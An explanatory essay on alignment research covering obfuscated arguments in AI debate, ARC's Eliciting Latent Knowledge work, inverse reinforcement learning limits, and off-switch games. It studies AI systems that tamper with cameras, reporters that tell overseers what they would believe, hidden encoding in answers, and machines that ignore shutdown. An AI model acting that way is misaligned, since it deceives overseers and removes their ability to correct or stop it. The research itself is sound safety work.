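Suppose that A is false, so that the flaw is in (1). Both parts of (2) are then true, because each leads to A ⇒ F, which is true. In (1), the false part is (1.1) if B is true and (1.2) if B is false. When A is true, both parts of (1) are true, and C determines which part of (2) is false. In every case, exactly one of the four statements is false, and each is equally likely to be false.

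Splitting a true statement gives two true ones, and splitting a false statement gives one true and one false, so exactly one of the final pieces, or leaves, is false however deep the argument goes. After ten levels there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, and a judge who checks 20 at random has a 20/1,024, or about 2%, chance of finding the false one.

| Levels of splitting | Leaves | False leaves | Chance that 20 random checks find the false one |
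|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 62.5% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 0.002% |

Debate was attractive because the debaters could avoid random checking. In the prime-counting debate from the 2018 paper, Bob knows the true count in every range, so he can find the number on which Alice is wrong in about ten challenges. In an obfuscated argument, the challenger has to guess where the error is, with a one-in-two chance of being right each time. The chance of ten correct guesses in a row is 1 in 1,024, the same as for picking a leaf at random.

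### Why honest and dishonest arguments look alike

The judge learns little by checking a few leaves. An honest argument with 1,024 leaves has no false ones, so if the judge checks 20, all of them will be true. With the obfuscated argument, there is still a 98% chance that all 20 will be true. A judge who began by thinking the two equally likely should, after finding 20 true leaves, be only about 50.5% confident that the argument is honest.

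The debaters' statements don't help the judge tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones either. In both cases, one debater says that the argument has so many reliable steps that the judge should trust it, and the other says that it probably contains an error but can't say where. Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs of obfuscation, but honest arguments can show them too. An obfuscated argument doesn't follow the reasoning that led anyone to the belief, but an honest debater may also have to replace a shortcut based on experience with a long argument that a layperson can follow. Obfuscated arguments are long and a single error ruins them, but the same is true of many honest ones. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two physics questions, each already had around 30 claims with less than half the tree complete. To side with the honest debater on a final claim, the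 judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

A judge could reject every long argument that might be obfuscated, and dishonest debaters would then gain nothing from them. In proof terms, this would preserve soundness (a dishonest debater can't win with a false claim) but lose completeness (an honest debater can win with a true one). Barnes wrote in 2025 that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. Losing completeness matters because people want to use advanced AI systems for questions whose honest answers need long arguments.

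An honest debater could still win by convincing the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw in their argument if there were one. But sometimes the honest debater doesn't know this, or knows it only by intuition. Barnes told Filan that some obfuscated arguments about mechanics looked fishy to her because reasoning about energy is generally simpler than reasoning about forces. In quantum physics, which she didn't know, she wouldn't have known what a reasonable argument looked like.

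### Obfuscation in ordinary language

*AI safety via debate* had already raised this difficulty in theory, asking whether an agent might slip in a statement with a hidden flaw that the opponent fails to point out. Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with raising, several years earlier, the general problem that the best play may be too hard to compute. The one observation they claimed as new was that people debating in ordinary language can often construct obfuscated arguments that are hard to tell from honest ones.

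Their recipe follows the logical construction loosely:

1. Start with the answer to be defended, which may be false.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that anyone who wrongly assumed it could use it to support the answer.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then treat both of these arguments in the same way.

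After enough rounds, the dishonest debater is either defending a true claim or is allowed to assume many false ones, from which a false conclusion follows easily.

Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They published trees for three of them, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The only way they saw to find the mistake was to look at every node. The trick was less obviously useful in free conversation, where a dishonest debater had easier ones, such as being vague or changing the subject. The earlier repairs exposed the problem by closing off those easier tricks.

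The evidence was thin, consisting of worked examples that the researchers had made and inspected themselves. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the transcripts. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that obfuscated arguments work, or established it in a way that should convince other people, though she felt pessimistic. It was also unclear whether physics is unusually suited to such arguments. Experiments with human debaters may even understate the danger, since people aren't naturally good at building these arguments and a model could learn to do it through training.

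### What debate loses

When debaters have limited ability, the questions debate can settle shrink from PSPACE, or from NEXP with cross-examination, to MA, the class of conclusions with a proof short enough to write out and check. Barnes and Christiano observed that debate then adds little, because both sides could write out their complete proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every line.

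Such arguments could still be far longer than a person could follow unaided, but they would have to be small compared with the computation used in training. The judge could also trust a longer argument if it were robust, meaning that it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. For example, if an argument with 1,024 steps fails only when at least 100 of them are false, checking 20 steps at random has about an 87% chance of finding a false one when the argument has failed.

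Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short or robust enough. They pointed out that experts are justified in being 90% confident about far more things than they could prove to a layperson step by step. An expert's concepts make reasoning compact, and the expert may trust them because of long experience. A model's knowledge may be similar. A rule of thumb that worked throughout its training could be reliable, but the debaters would have to defend it with claims about how well it did on each part of the training data, which neither of them remembers.

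Iterated amplification has the same weakness, because a question can be split into subquestions that the model can't answer. The tree of subquestions then gives a wrong answer, and a supervisor can't always tell it from a well-split tree without unpacking all of it.

### Later studies with human judges

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people answer questions more accurately after reading opposing arguments. The experiment used long texts with multiple-choice questions. People who knew a text wrote a convincing explanation for the correct answer and another for an incorrect one, and people who hadn't read the whole text tried to choose between the two answers. The explanations didn't make their choices more accurate.

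With only one turn, debaters can't reply to each other, which is a defining part of debate. A second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), added a round of counter-arguments. Judges did about as well with the arguments as without them, and the researchers concluded that debate isn't a helpful format for such questions.

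These results are evidence against the hope that any exchange of opposing arguments helps a judge. They are weaker evidence against the 2018 proposal, in which debate gets its power from having many turns. With a fixed number of turns, even perfect debaters can settle only a limited class of problems, and settling every problem in PSPACE requires more turns as questions get longer. Parrish and colleagues' debates also had no rule for narrowing the dispute to a single claim.

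Other experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer without an opponent. In an experiment published in 2024, Khan and colleagues had the consultant argue separately for the correct and the incorrect answer. This imitates a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the person giving the feedback can't tell good answers from bad. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, that suggests an opponent helps a judge who would otherwise have only a possibly dishonest adviser.

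*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) groups this study with one by Michael and colleagues from 2023 and three others from 2023 and 2024, and says that all five evaluated debate by its effect on the accuracy of the judge, who could be a person or a weaker model. This measure can detect whether debate helps on average, but it wasn't designed to detect an argument whose flaw neither side can find. Such obfuscated arguments need questions on which the better-informed debater can't look up a refutation. Reading-comprehension questions may therefore also be a poor place to look for them, because a debater who has the text can usually find the passage that refutes a false claim.

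### Beating a baseline and being right almost always

Irving made this criticism in June 2025, in the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), which proposes a new protocol to deal with obfuscation. He wrote that experiments on scalable oversight since the original work had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", and that too little detailed experimental work had followed as a result. Barnes agreed. She wanted well-informed, well-trained judges to engage deeply with each debate, and to know whether they got the right answer "with very high reliability" rather than whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Detecting a small margin, she added, requires many judgements, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

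The arithmetic supports her. To show by the usual statistical standards that debate raises accuracy from 70% to 75%, a study needs roughly 1,250 judgements with debate and as many without. That takes more than 400 hours at ten minutes per judgement, or 2,500 hours at the one hour per question that the best judges of 2019 spent. The stricter standard needs far fewer judgements. If judges are right 29 times in a row, the experimenter can rule out an accuracy of 90% or less at the same 5% significance level. If a dishonest strategy wins repeatedly, the experimenters will notice within a few debates and can then study how it works.

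The two standards also have different implications for training. Suppose that judges are right 75% of the time alone and 85% of the time with debate. Debate succeeds by the usual measure, but if a particular kind of false argument reliably wins on the remaining 15% of questions, training will reward the model for using it there, and the model may learn to use it elsewhere. An average over debates by people who never practised this kind of argument can't measure how often it would work for a model that had practised it millions of times.

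In the same discussion, Barnes raised two doubts about her own findings. Her recipe might not work for arbitrary claims, even under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. The honest debaters in her experiments might also have used poor tactics instead of building more robust arguments from independent lines of evidence. If compact, robust arguments exist for most of what a model knows, obfuscation would rarely matter. She thought exceptions were easy to find, though perhaps uncommon, and cited Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate a language without seeing a translation. Such a model may know what a sentence means but have no short argument for that meaning that a person could check.

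Barnes didn't think the new protocol solved the examples from 2020, because its guarantee that honest debaters can win covers only arguments that survive small errors in the estimated probabilities. Irving, who was working with the UK's AI Security Institute, hoped for more experiments with human participants and for datasets built to probe obfuscated arguments. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about separate research on debates between AI systems, set the similarly strict aim that a person should be able to choose very robustly between two answers.

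Jacob Pfau suggested a dataset of questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters, not the judge, would see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural, a matter of mathematical taste. Pfau added that it was unclear what independent evidence would look like for such a question.

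## Searching for counterexamples on paper

Barnes and Christiano needed people to play the debaters before they could see how a debate went wrong. In a counterexample search, which needs no participants, one researcher proposes a training strategy and another invents scenarios that break it. Christiano made this his main method at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit he founded in 2021. The fullest published example, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021), works through nine training strategies for a single problem and argues that none would work in every case.

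### The vault and the camera

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including what its supervisors can't check. Christiano and colleagues illustrated it with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People can watch the vault through a camera, but its machinery is too complicated for them to operate. The system's predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate the forecast videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose forecast video that model rates highly.

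Some sequences of actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, and another might tamper with the camera so that it always shows a diamond. The forecast video would look perfect either way. But the predictor couldn't forecast the false picture correctly unless something in its computation reflected the tampering, so the model already contains the information people lack. Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal results and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

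Training might produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person who saw the video would believe and gives that as its answer. If a thief has left a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

To make the comparison precise, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which, used to calculate probabilities for the unseen variables from the observed ones. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the person's has a single variable for where the diamond is. The direct translator goes through the points, finds the diamond and sets the person's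 variable to match. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, and does the rest of its reasoning in the person's net.

### The rules of the game

Each round has a builder and a breaker, and one researcher can play both:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, including how the predictor and the person reason.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in that case.
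4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the test case contradicts itself, or that training would favour the good reporter after all.

If the builder's argument succeeds, the breaker needs a new test case; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. The builder can't win by saying that a test case is unlikely.

The breaker's counterexample must also involve a question about something concrete, an answer that is clearly wrong, and strong reason to think the model has the right answer. The vault example meets all three conditions when the predictor correctly forecasts the effects of a theft and the reporter denies that the theft happened. The builder's strategy must also be competitive, meaning it uses only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone.

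### Strategies that improve the training data

The baseline strategy trains the reporter on easy cases. A weak AI system operates the vault, so people can tell from the video what happened and label the answers. The builder hopes the reporter will also answer truthfully in cases people can't follow, because translating the predictor's results seems the most natural way to get the easy answers right.

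The human simulator also gets all the easy answers right, because a person who understands what happened believes the truth. The training data therefore favours neither reporter if every label is correct, and favours the human simulator if people make mistakes. With ten wrong labels in 1,000, the human simulator can match all 1,000, while a direct translator that is always right matches 990. The baseline assumes that if a reporter correctly answers the questions people can check, it will also correctly answer the ones they can't, but the training data can't guarantee this.

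In another strategy, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that nothing is wrong. Training penalises a reporter that imitates this observer, because its answer is wrong.

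The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates an observer who checks for all 100 flaws. This reporter matches the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does. It fails only when the AI system exploits something that no human knows about, such as an unfamiliar physical effect in the camera's transistors. The strategy assumed that labels from a better-informed person would reward something other than better human reasoning.

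The next idea is to extend what people know by using AI assistants trained by debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling. The assistants could run experiments and explain the results, and the operator could then label cases that nobody understood before. For the sake of argument, Christiano and colleagues assumed that these methods work as intended, with no obfuscated arguments or other failures.

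They still found a counterexample. Gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small adjustments, may acquire some knowledge more cheaply than any process people can follow. A future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might cost far less to train than a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does. If so, assistants trained on a competitive budget can't teach people everything the predictor has learned. A reporter that imitates the best-informed person the budget allows would match every label but miss any tampering that relies on knowledge the predictor has and that person lacks.

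This counterexample exposed an assumption in the 2018 proposals that, with similar resources, people with AI help can learn whatever a model learns. The worry was older than the proposals. In a 2016 online discussion of amplification, critics had asked how people who know only one of two languages could supervise translation between them. Christiano later wrote that he thought someone had always been able to tell a story about how iterated amplification might fail. The 2021 report added a case in which the assumption fails even if everything else works.

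A more speculative strategy, imitative generalization, searches directly for the change to a person's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. This might find knowledge that ordinary science would miss. But the best predictive model may contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber", in which case a person who adopted it could use it to label only the video. Christiano and colleagues compared this to receiving the code of a program that simulates our universe. They thought people might eventually match the code to everyday objects, and that the right match might be obvious once found, but they couldn't say how people would recognise it for every possible model. They called this problem ontology identification, an ontology being the set of concepts a model uses to describe the world.

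### Strategies that penalise the bad reporter

All the strategies so far judge reporters by their answers, and the human simulator can match any answers that people are able to label. Christiano and colleagues therefore turned to penalties on how a reporter works. (Unsupervised probes for truth, a later line of research, also look inside the model, but without human labels.) Training then minimises

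error on the labelled questions + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Since both reporters have the same error, training favours whichever has the smaller penalty.

The strategy of penalising complexity assumed that the direct translator would stay simpler than the human simulator, however strange the predictor became. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons, whereas the translator needs only to define each human concept in the predictor's terms. But the size of the human simulator depends only on the person, while the translator grows as the predictor's concepts move further from the person's. A predictor might represent the world as solid objects, molecules, atoms or fields, and each step makes it harder to define something like the number of people in a room. If the human simulator needs ten million parameters and each step adds three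 million to the translator, the translator is simpler for up to three steps, but from the fourth onwards the penalty favours the human simulator.

Penalising computation time relies on a similar contrast. The human simulator has to reason through a person's whole picture of the world to answer a single question, whereas the translator might just look up the answer. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables and the answer depends on many of them, looking it up also takes a lot of computation.

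The builder has a better reply here, which is that the predictor has already done a lot of reasoning that the translator can reuse, and a larger predictor does more of it. The breaker must then assume that the human simulator's reasoning is easy, at least for the questions used in training. Some inferences, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, are too hard for any reporter, so they may not separate the translator from the human simulator. The penalty works only if some questions are hard for the human simulator and easy for the translator, and researchers can find them. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that this is possible, and they considered the penalty more promising than the earlier strategies.

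Eliciting Latent Knowledge also considers penalizing a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The predictor generates its forecast video last. The human simulator needs that video, while the honest translator can stop once the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. The breaker's counterexample is a thief who takes control of the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the thief controls the camera, people will believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be stolen is not yet settled. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either the truth or what people will believe reads less of the computation than the honest translator, and it reports that the diamond is safe. The penalty assumed that the predictor would work out what happens to the diamond before it settled what people would believe.

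A direct translator works only with the predictor it was built for, so another penalty targets reporters that work with many predictors. A human simulator can avoid this penalty by checking which predictor it has and giving nonsense answers if the predictor is unfamiliar. Penalising inconsistent answers across similar situations was harder to defeat. Christiano and colleagues gave only general reasons to expect that a bad reporter could keep its answers consistent, and called their argument "very far from watertight".

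### The prize contest

At the start of 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to play the builder. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any strategy that survived all the published counterexamples, and $50,000 for one that ARC hadn't considered and that was either promising enough or took a new idea to break. The announcement listed the features of the hardest test cases. For example, translation can be arbitrarily more complex than imitating a person, and there may be no action that would reveal tampering after it happens. Contestants could also win by arguing that some of these features are impossible or contradict each other.

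According to its *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. No one won the top prize of $50,000. Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC said it had underestimated how much they would overlap. This suggests that the search covered the obvious ideas, although everyone had started from the same report.

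The largest group of winners proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers help another AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. An honest description of the room should help, but the reporter could also help by encoding information in its choice of words while giving the answers a person would believe. Contestants tried to prevent this by restricting the form of the answers. ARC replied that the reporter could hide the code in details that people can't check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. That example is easy to exclude, but whenever tampering is possible, people will be uncertain about many other details.

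Several other counterexamples recurred. Some proposals rewarded reporters whose answers differ between situations that look the same on camera, since a human simulator gives the same answer in both. But a reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories that fit the video, so its answers vary without being any more accurate. Other proposals relied on finding signs that a reporter contains a model of human reasoning. Cryptographers think it may be possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that reading its code reveals only what it does, so a scrambled human simulator could show no such signs. The example of the thief who first takes control of the camera was also used against proposals that limited how much of the predictor a reporter could read.

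Three of the listed prizes, including one shared by Barnes and Nate Thomas, went to proposals that train a series of reporters alongside increasingly capable predictors. If translation is the easiest method at the start, each new reporter should need only a small change to remain honest. The Alignment Research Center compared this to machine-learning researchers' common hope that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest. Its counterexample is a predictor that develops a second, different way of forecasting. The new method has little influence at first, but translating it takes an entirely new translator, and adding a human simulator for that part may be easier. The proposals work only if the predictor's knowledge changes gradually, as well as its performance.

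### Whether one story of failure is enough

Christiano argues for rejecting a strategy over a single plausible failure, partly because there might be little time to find another if it failed in practice. A method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people might work until they can and then fail quickly, and the warning signs might appear late. A strategy that works however a model thinks wouldn't depend on guessing correctly what future models will be like.

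The stricter standard may also make research easier. Christiano and colleagues argued that they could test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one, and that simple imaginary cases are easier to reason about than real networks. They expected the search to end either with a strategy that seems to work on paper and is ready for experiments, or with a test case so hard that it casts doubt on whether ELK is possible. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

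The obvious objection is that real networks may never resemble the test cases. No one expects a trained network to reason with a single tidy Bayes net, and Christiano and colleagues admitted that their example of a predictor built on low-level physics wasn't very realistic. A contest participant later argued that it would be more natural to rank strategies by how much they reduce the chance of a bad outcome. A strategy that fails only in strange circumstances could still be the best available.

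A counterexample sometimes fails because its details are implausible. Christiano once imagined a model that predicts the world by simulating physics in detail, then realised that the simulation would have to include the computer running it, which is impossible. He dropped that version but kept the worry behind it, because a model could still use concepts more basic than ours, or different from them, without simulating everything.

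ARC's other reply is that its conclusions don't depend on Bayes nets. ARC tried several other simple accounts of how the predictor and the person might reason, such as logical deduction from a set of premises, and found that similar counterexamples applied to all of them. It also thought it would be odd if a training method worked on messy, realistic models but failed on simple ones, since nothing about a simple model forces its reporter to lie.

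This answers the objection that the failures come from one artificial model of thinking. It doesn't show that real networks meet the condition behind most of the counterexamples, that imitating a person is easier than translating. Models based on logical deduction or Bayes nets can both be set up to meet this condition, but only experiments can show whether a particular network does. Searching on paper helps mainly by identifying what to measure, a point Christiano and colleagues also made about its practical use. A counterexample is therefore strong evidence that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but only weak evidence that it will fail in practice.

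The method also relies on judging what a model "knows" without defining knowledge. In a discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the ELK report, Christiano said that this was tolerable as long as strategies failed in clear cases, such as a missing diamond, and that precise definitions might matter later. Charlie Steiner argued there that even "the same diamond" depends on how people see the world, and that a system optimising hard enough might find cases where this matters.

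### From reporters to explanations

After the contest, ARC shifted from mainly looking for better penalties to trying to explain why a predictor produces its forecasts. In the vault, the predictor usually forecasts a picture of a diamond because there is a diamond in front of the camera. If researchers could explain the normal forecasts, they could flag one that has a different cause, such as tampering. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It would let people reject a suspicious plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

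*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), divided the center's plan into three parts: defining an explanation mathematically, finding explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a particular case happens for the reason an explanation gives. It named finding explanations as the main technical risk because there was no simple reason to think it feasible. ARC used heuristic arguments, which, unlike proofs, give a best estimate that can be revised. A basic rule of these arguments is to treat quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC said that formalising this rule was central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

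David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC as a theorist for a little over a year, became sceptical and explained why in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. One of his main objections concerned capacity allocation. An explanation can't cover everything a large model does, so the method for finding explanations needs a way to allocate limited computation and detail. Matolcsi argued that solving this problem is essential for explaining anything interesting, that it seems extremely hard, and that nobody knows how to do it. ARC planned to let the measure of an explanation's quality determine what deserves attention, but this requires a measure that gets those priorities right.

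In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* describes as understanding a network's outputs better than random testing can. If a model fails catastrophically on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. ARC wants to estimate such risks from the network's internal workings. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that some method of doing this always performs at least as well as sampling.

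The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, uses prime factors to illustrate the difference between sampling and the method ARC calls mechanistic. Each number below 2³⁰ gets the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value. If 520 of 1,000 checked numbers have the value +1 and 480 have −1, their values sum to 40. Sampling treats the unchecked numbers as similar to the checked ones, which gives an estimate of 40/1,000 = 0.04. The mechanistic method treats the unchecked numbers as balancing out, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. It avoids inferring unseen behaviour from seen behaviour because a model that training has shaped to look good might behave differently on inputs nobody has checked. The estimate depends on the assumption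 of balance, but ARC claims more broadly that whenever such an assumption fails, there is a further argument that would correct it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, more efficiently than sampling does. The result applies on average to networks with random weights and random inputs. By May 2026, ARC had announced a contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve such algorithms.

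Trained networks are harder than random ones because training adds structure. *A Mike's-Eye View* reports that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure would be a serious warning sign. The scrambled programs from the prize contest are a problem here too, since no one could estimate a scrambled network's behaviour from its finished weights. ARC's answer is to watch the network during training and record each structure as it forms. The account also says ARC has spent little time on realistic inputs or on what an aligned system should aim for. Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part closest to the original vault problem, is mostly on hold because nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Christiano has since returned to ARC as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he called the agenda "an ambitious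 bet" and said he planned to spend most of the next six months on it.

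## Proofs that a goal cannot be reached as stated

A counterexample can be met with the reply that real models won't behave that way, but a proof covers every case that meets its premises, so anyone who still wants to reach the goal has to change the premises. Short proofs have exposed hidden assumptions in three ideas: learning what people want by watching them, keeping a machine unsure of what people want so that it will let them switch it off, and finding what a model knows without labelled examples.

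### Learning what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out a person's goals from their behaviour, so that nobody has to write the goals down. An algorithm searches for a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, under which the behaviour makes sense. Most of these algorithms assume that people act optimally apart from random slips. But people also repeat the same mistakes, so an algorithm that allows for this has to infer both what a person wants and how well the person plans.

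Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person's way of planning as a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns the action the person will choose in every situation. Suppose someone takes the lift instead of the stairs every morning. At least three explanations fit:

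| Planner | Reward for the lift | Reward for the stairs | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Lift |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Lift |
| Fixed: takes the lift whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Lift |

The person may like the lift, dislike it or not care. The one-step general proof is that some planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is, so every reward function fits that behaviour.

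More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the algorithm knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities, such as the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward changes no choice, so a machine that gets only the scale wrong still does what the person wants, while one that gets the sign wrong does the opposite.

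When many explanations fit a person's behaviour, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest, but this doesn't reliably separate a correct account from its exact opposite, because the two are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the three explanations in the table add very little to that. Reversing both a planner and its reward, for example, takes two minus signs.

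A realistic account is probably longer than any of these, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offered the claim that a realistic account is longer as a conjecture, since nobody can define such an account precisely. Their whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any explanation short.

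People still judge each other's wishes constantly and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share "normative assumptions", their term for beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as a mistake. The proof leaves open whether a few of these would be enough.

They also considered examining the person's reasoning. In their example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob and judge from his confident manner that he will win. The two rewards are exact opposites. Her reasoning would show which one she has, but an observer would first have to know which parts of it represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner.

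The most common added assumption is noisy rationality, which means that people choose better options more often, but not always. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which it explained behaviour better on several data sets, and studies by Owain Evans and colleagues in which it failed because people's mistakes were systematic. Suppose the person in the lift wants the exercise but gives in to habit every morning. If an algorithm assumes that people take the option they prefer nine times in ten, ten mornings in the lift multiply the odds that this person prefers the lift by 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion.

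In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward goes wrong. They consider it practically impossible for a simple model to capture the true relationship between preferences and behaviour.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers people who value the future inconsistently, for example by caring a lot about a day's delay now but little about the same delay next year. In some environments, even with an exact model of this bias, their choices leave the reward too ambiguous to work out what they would choose if they were consistent.

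Economists who estimate preferences have a similar problem, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If a person faces ten situations with three possible actions in each, there are thirty rewards to estimate. The person's choice probabilities provide only twenty independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each situation must add up to one. Economists and machine-learning researchers make different assumptions to settle the rewards, depending on their goals, and the choices alone can't show which assumptions are right.

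### Machines that let people switch them off

A machine can't achieve its goal while it is off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to disable its off switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proposed to remove this reason by making the machine unsure of its goal. Their model is a case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which more recent research also calls an assistance game. The person and the machine share a goal, but only the person knows what it is, as the forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* explains. ("Corrigible" describes a machine that lets people correct it or shut it down.)

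In the off-switch game, the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the machine off. Switching off is worth 0. The machine's best choice depends on what it believes about the action and about the person:

| Machine's belief about the action | Person's mistakes | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
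| +10 or −10 with equal chance | None | 0 | 5 |
| +10 or −10 with equal chance | One time in ten | 0 | 4 |
| Certainly +10 | None | 10 | 10 |
| Certainly +10 | One time in ten | 10 | 9 |

When the machine is unsure, a person who makes no mistakes allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 5 on average. When the machine is certain that the action is good, the person can't give it any new information, and a mistaken shutdown would lose the 10.

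Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse for the machine than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. A machine that is certain whether the action is good has reason to defer only to a person who never errs. They thought a machine sometimes shouldn't defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't give the child an off switch.

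Between these extremes, the machine compares its confidence with the person's reliability. If a good action gains 10, a bad one loses 10, and the person errs one time in ten, the machine defers until it is more than 90% sure that the action is good. Both the confidence and the reliability are the machine's own estimates, and the result on preferences and planning shows that watching the person isn't enough to determine how reliable they are. Making the machine as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem either, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it ineffective. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff.

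*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed, ten months after the original paper, that a programming error can make a machine disregard a person's recommendation. In the example, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal chance and only the person knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a one in ten chance that a programmer typed a plus instead of the minus, in which case the machine calculates 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends.

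In 5% of cases, the error coincides with the bad value of θ and the person loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% can raise the average by at most 1.9, so the person loses on average whatever instructions they give. An off switch that the machine may ignore doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates that continuing is worth at least 2 and shutting down is worth nothing. The earlier theorems don't apply because they assume that the machine's beliefs about the goal are correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed mistakes in the machine's model as a subject for future work.

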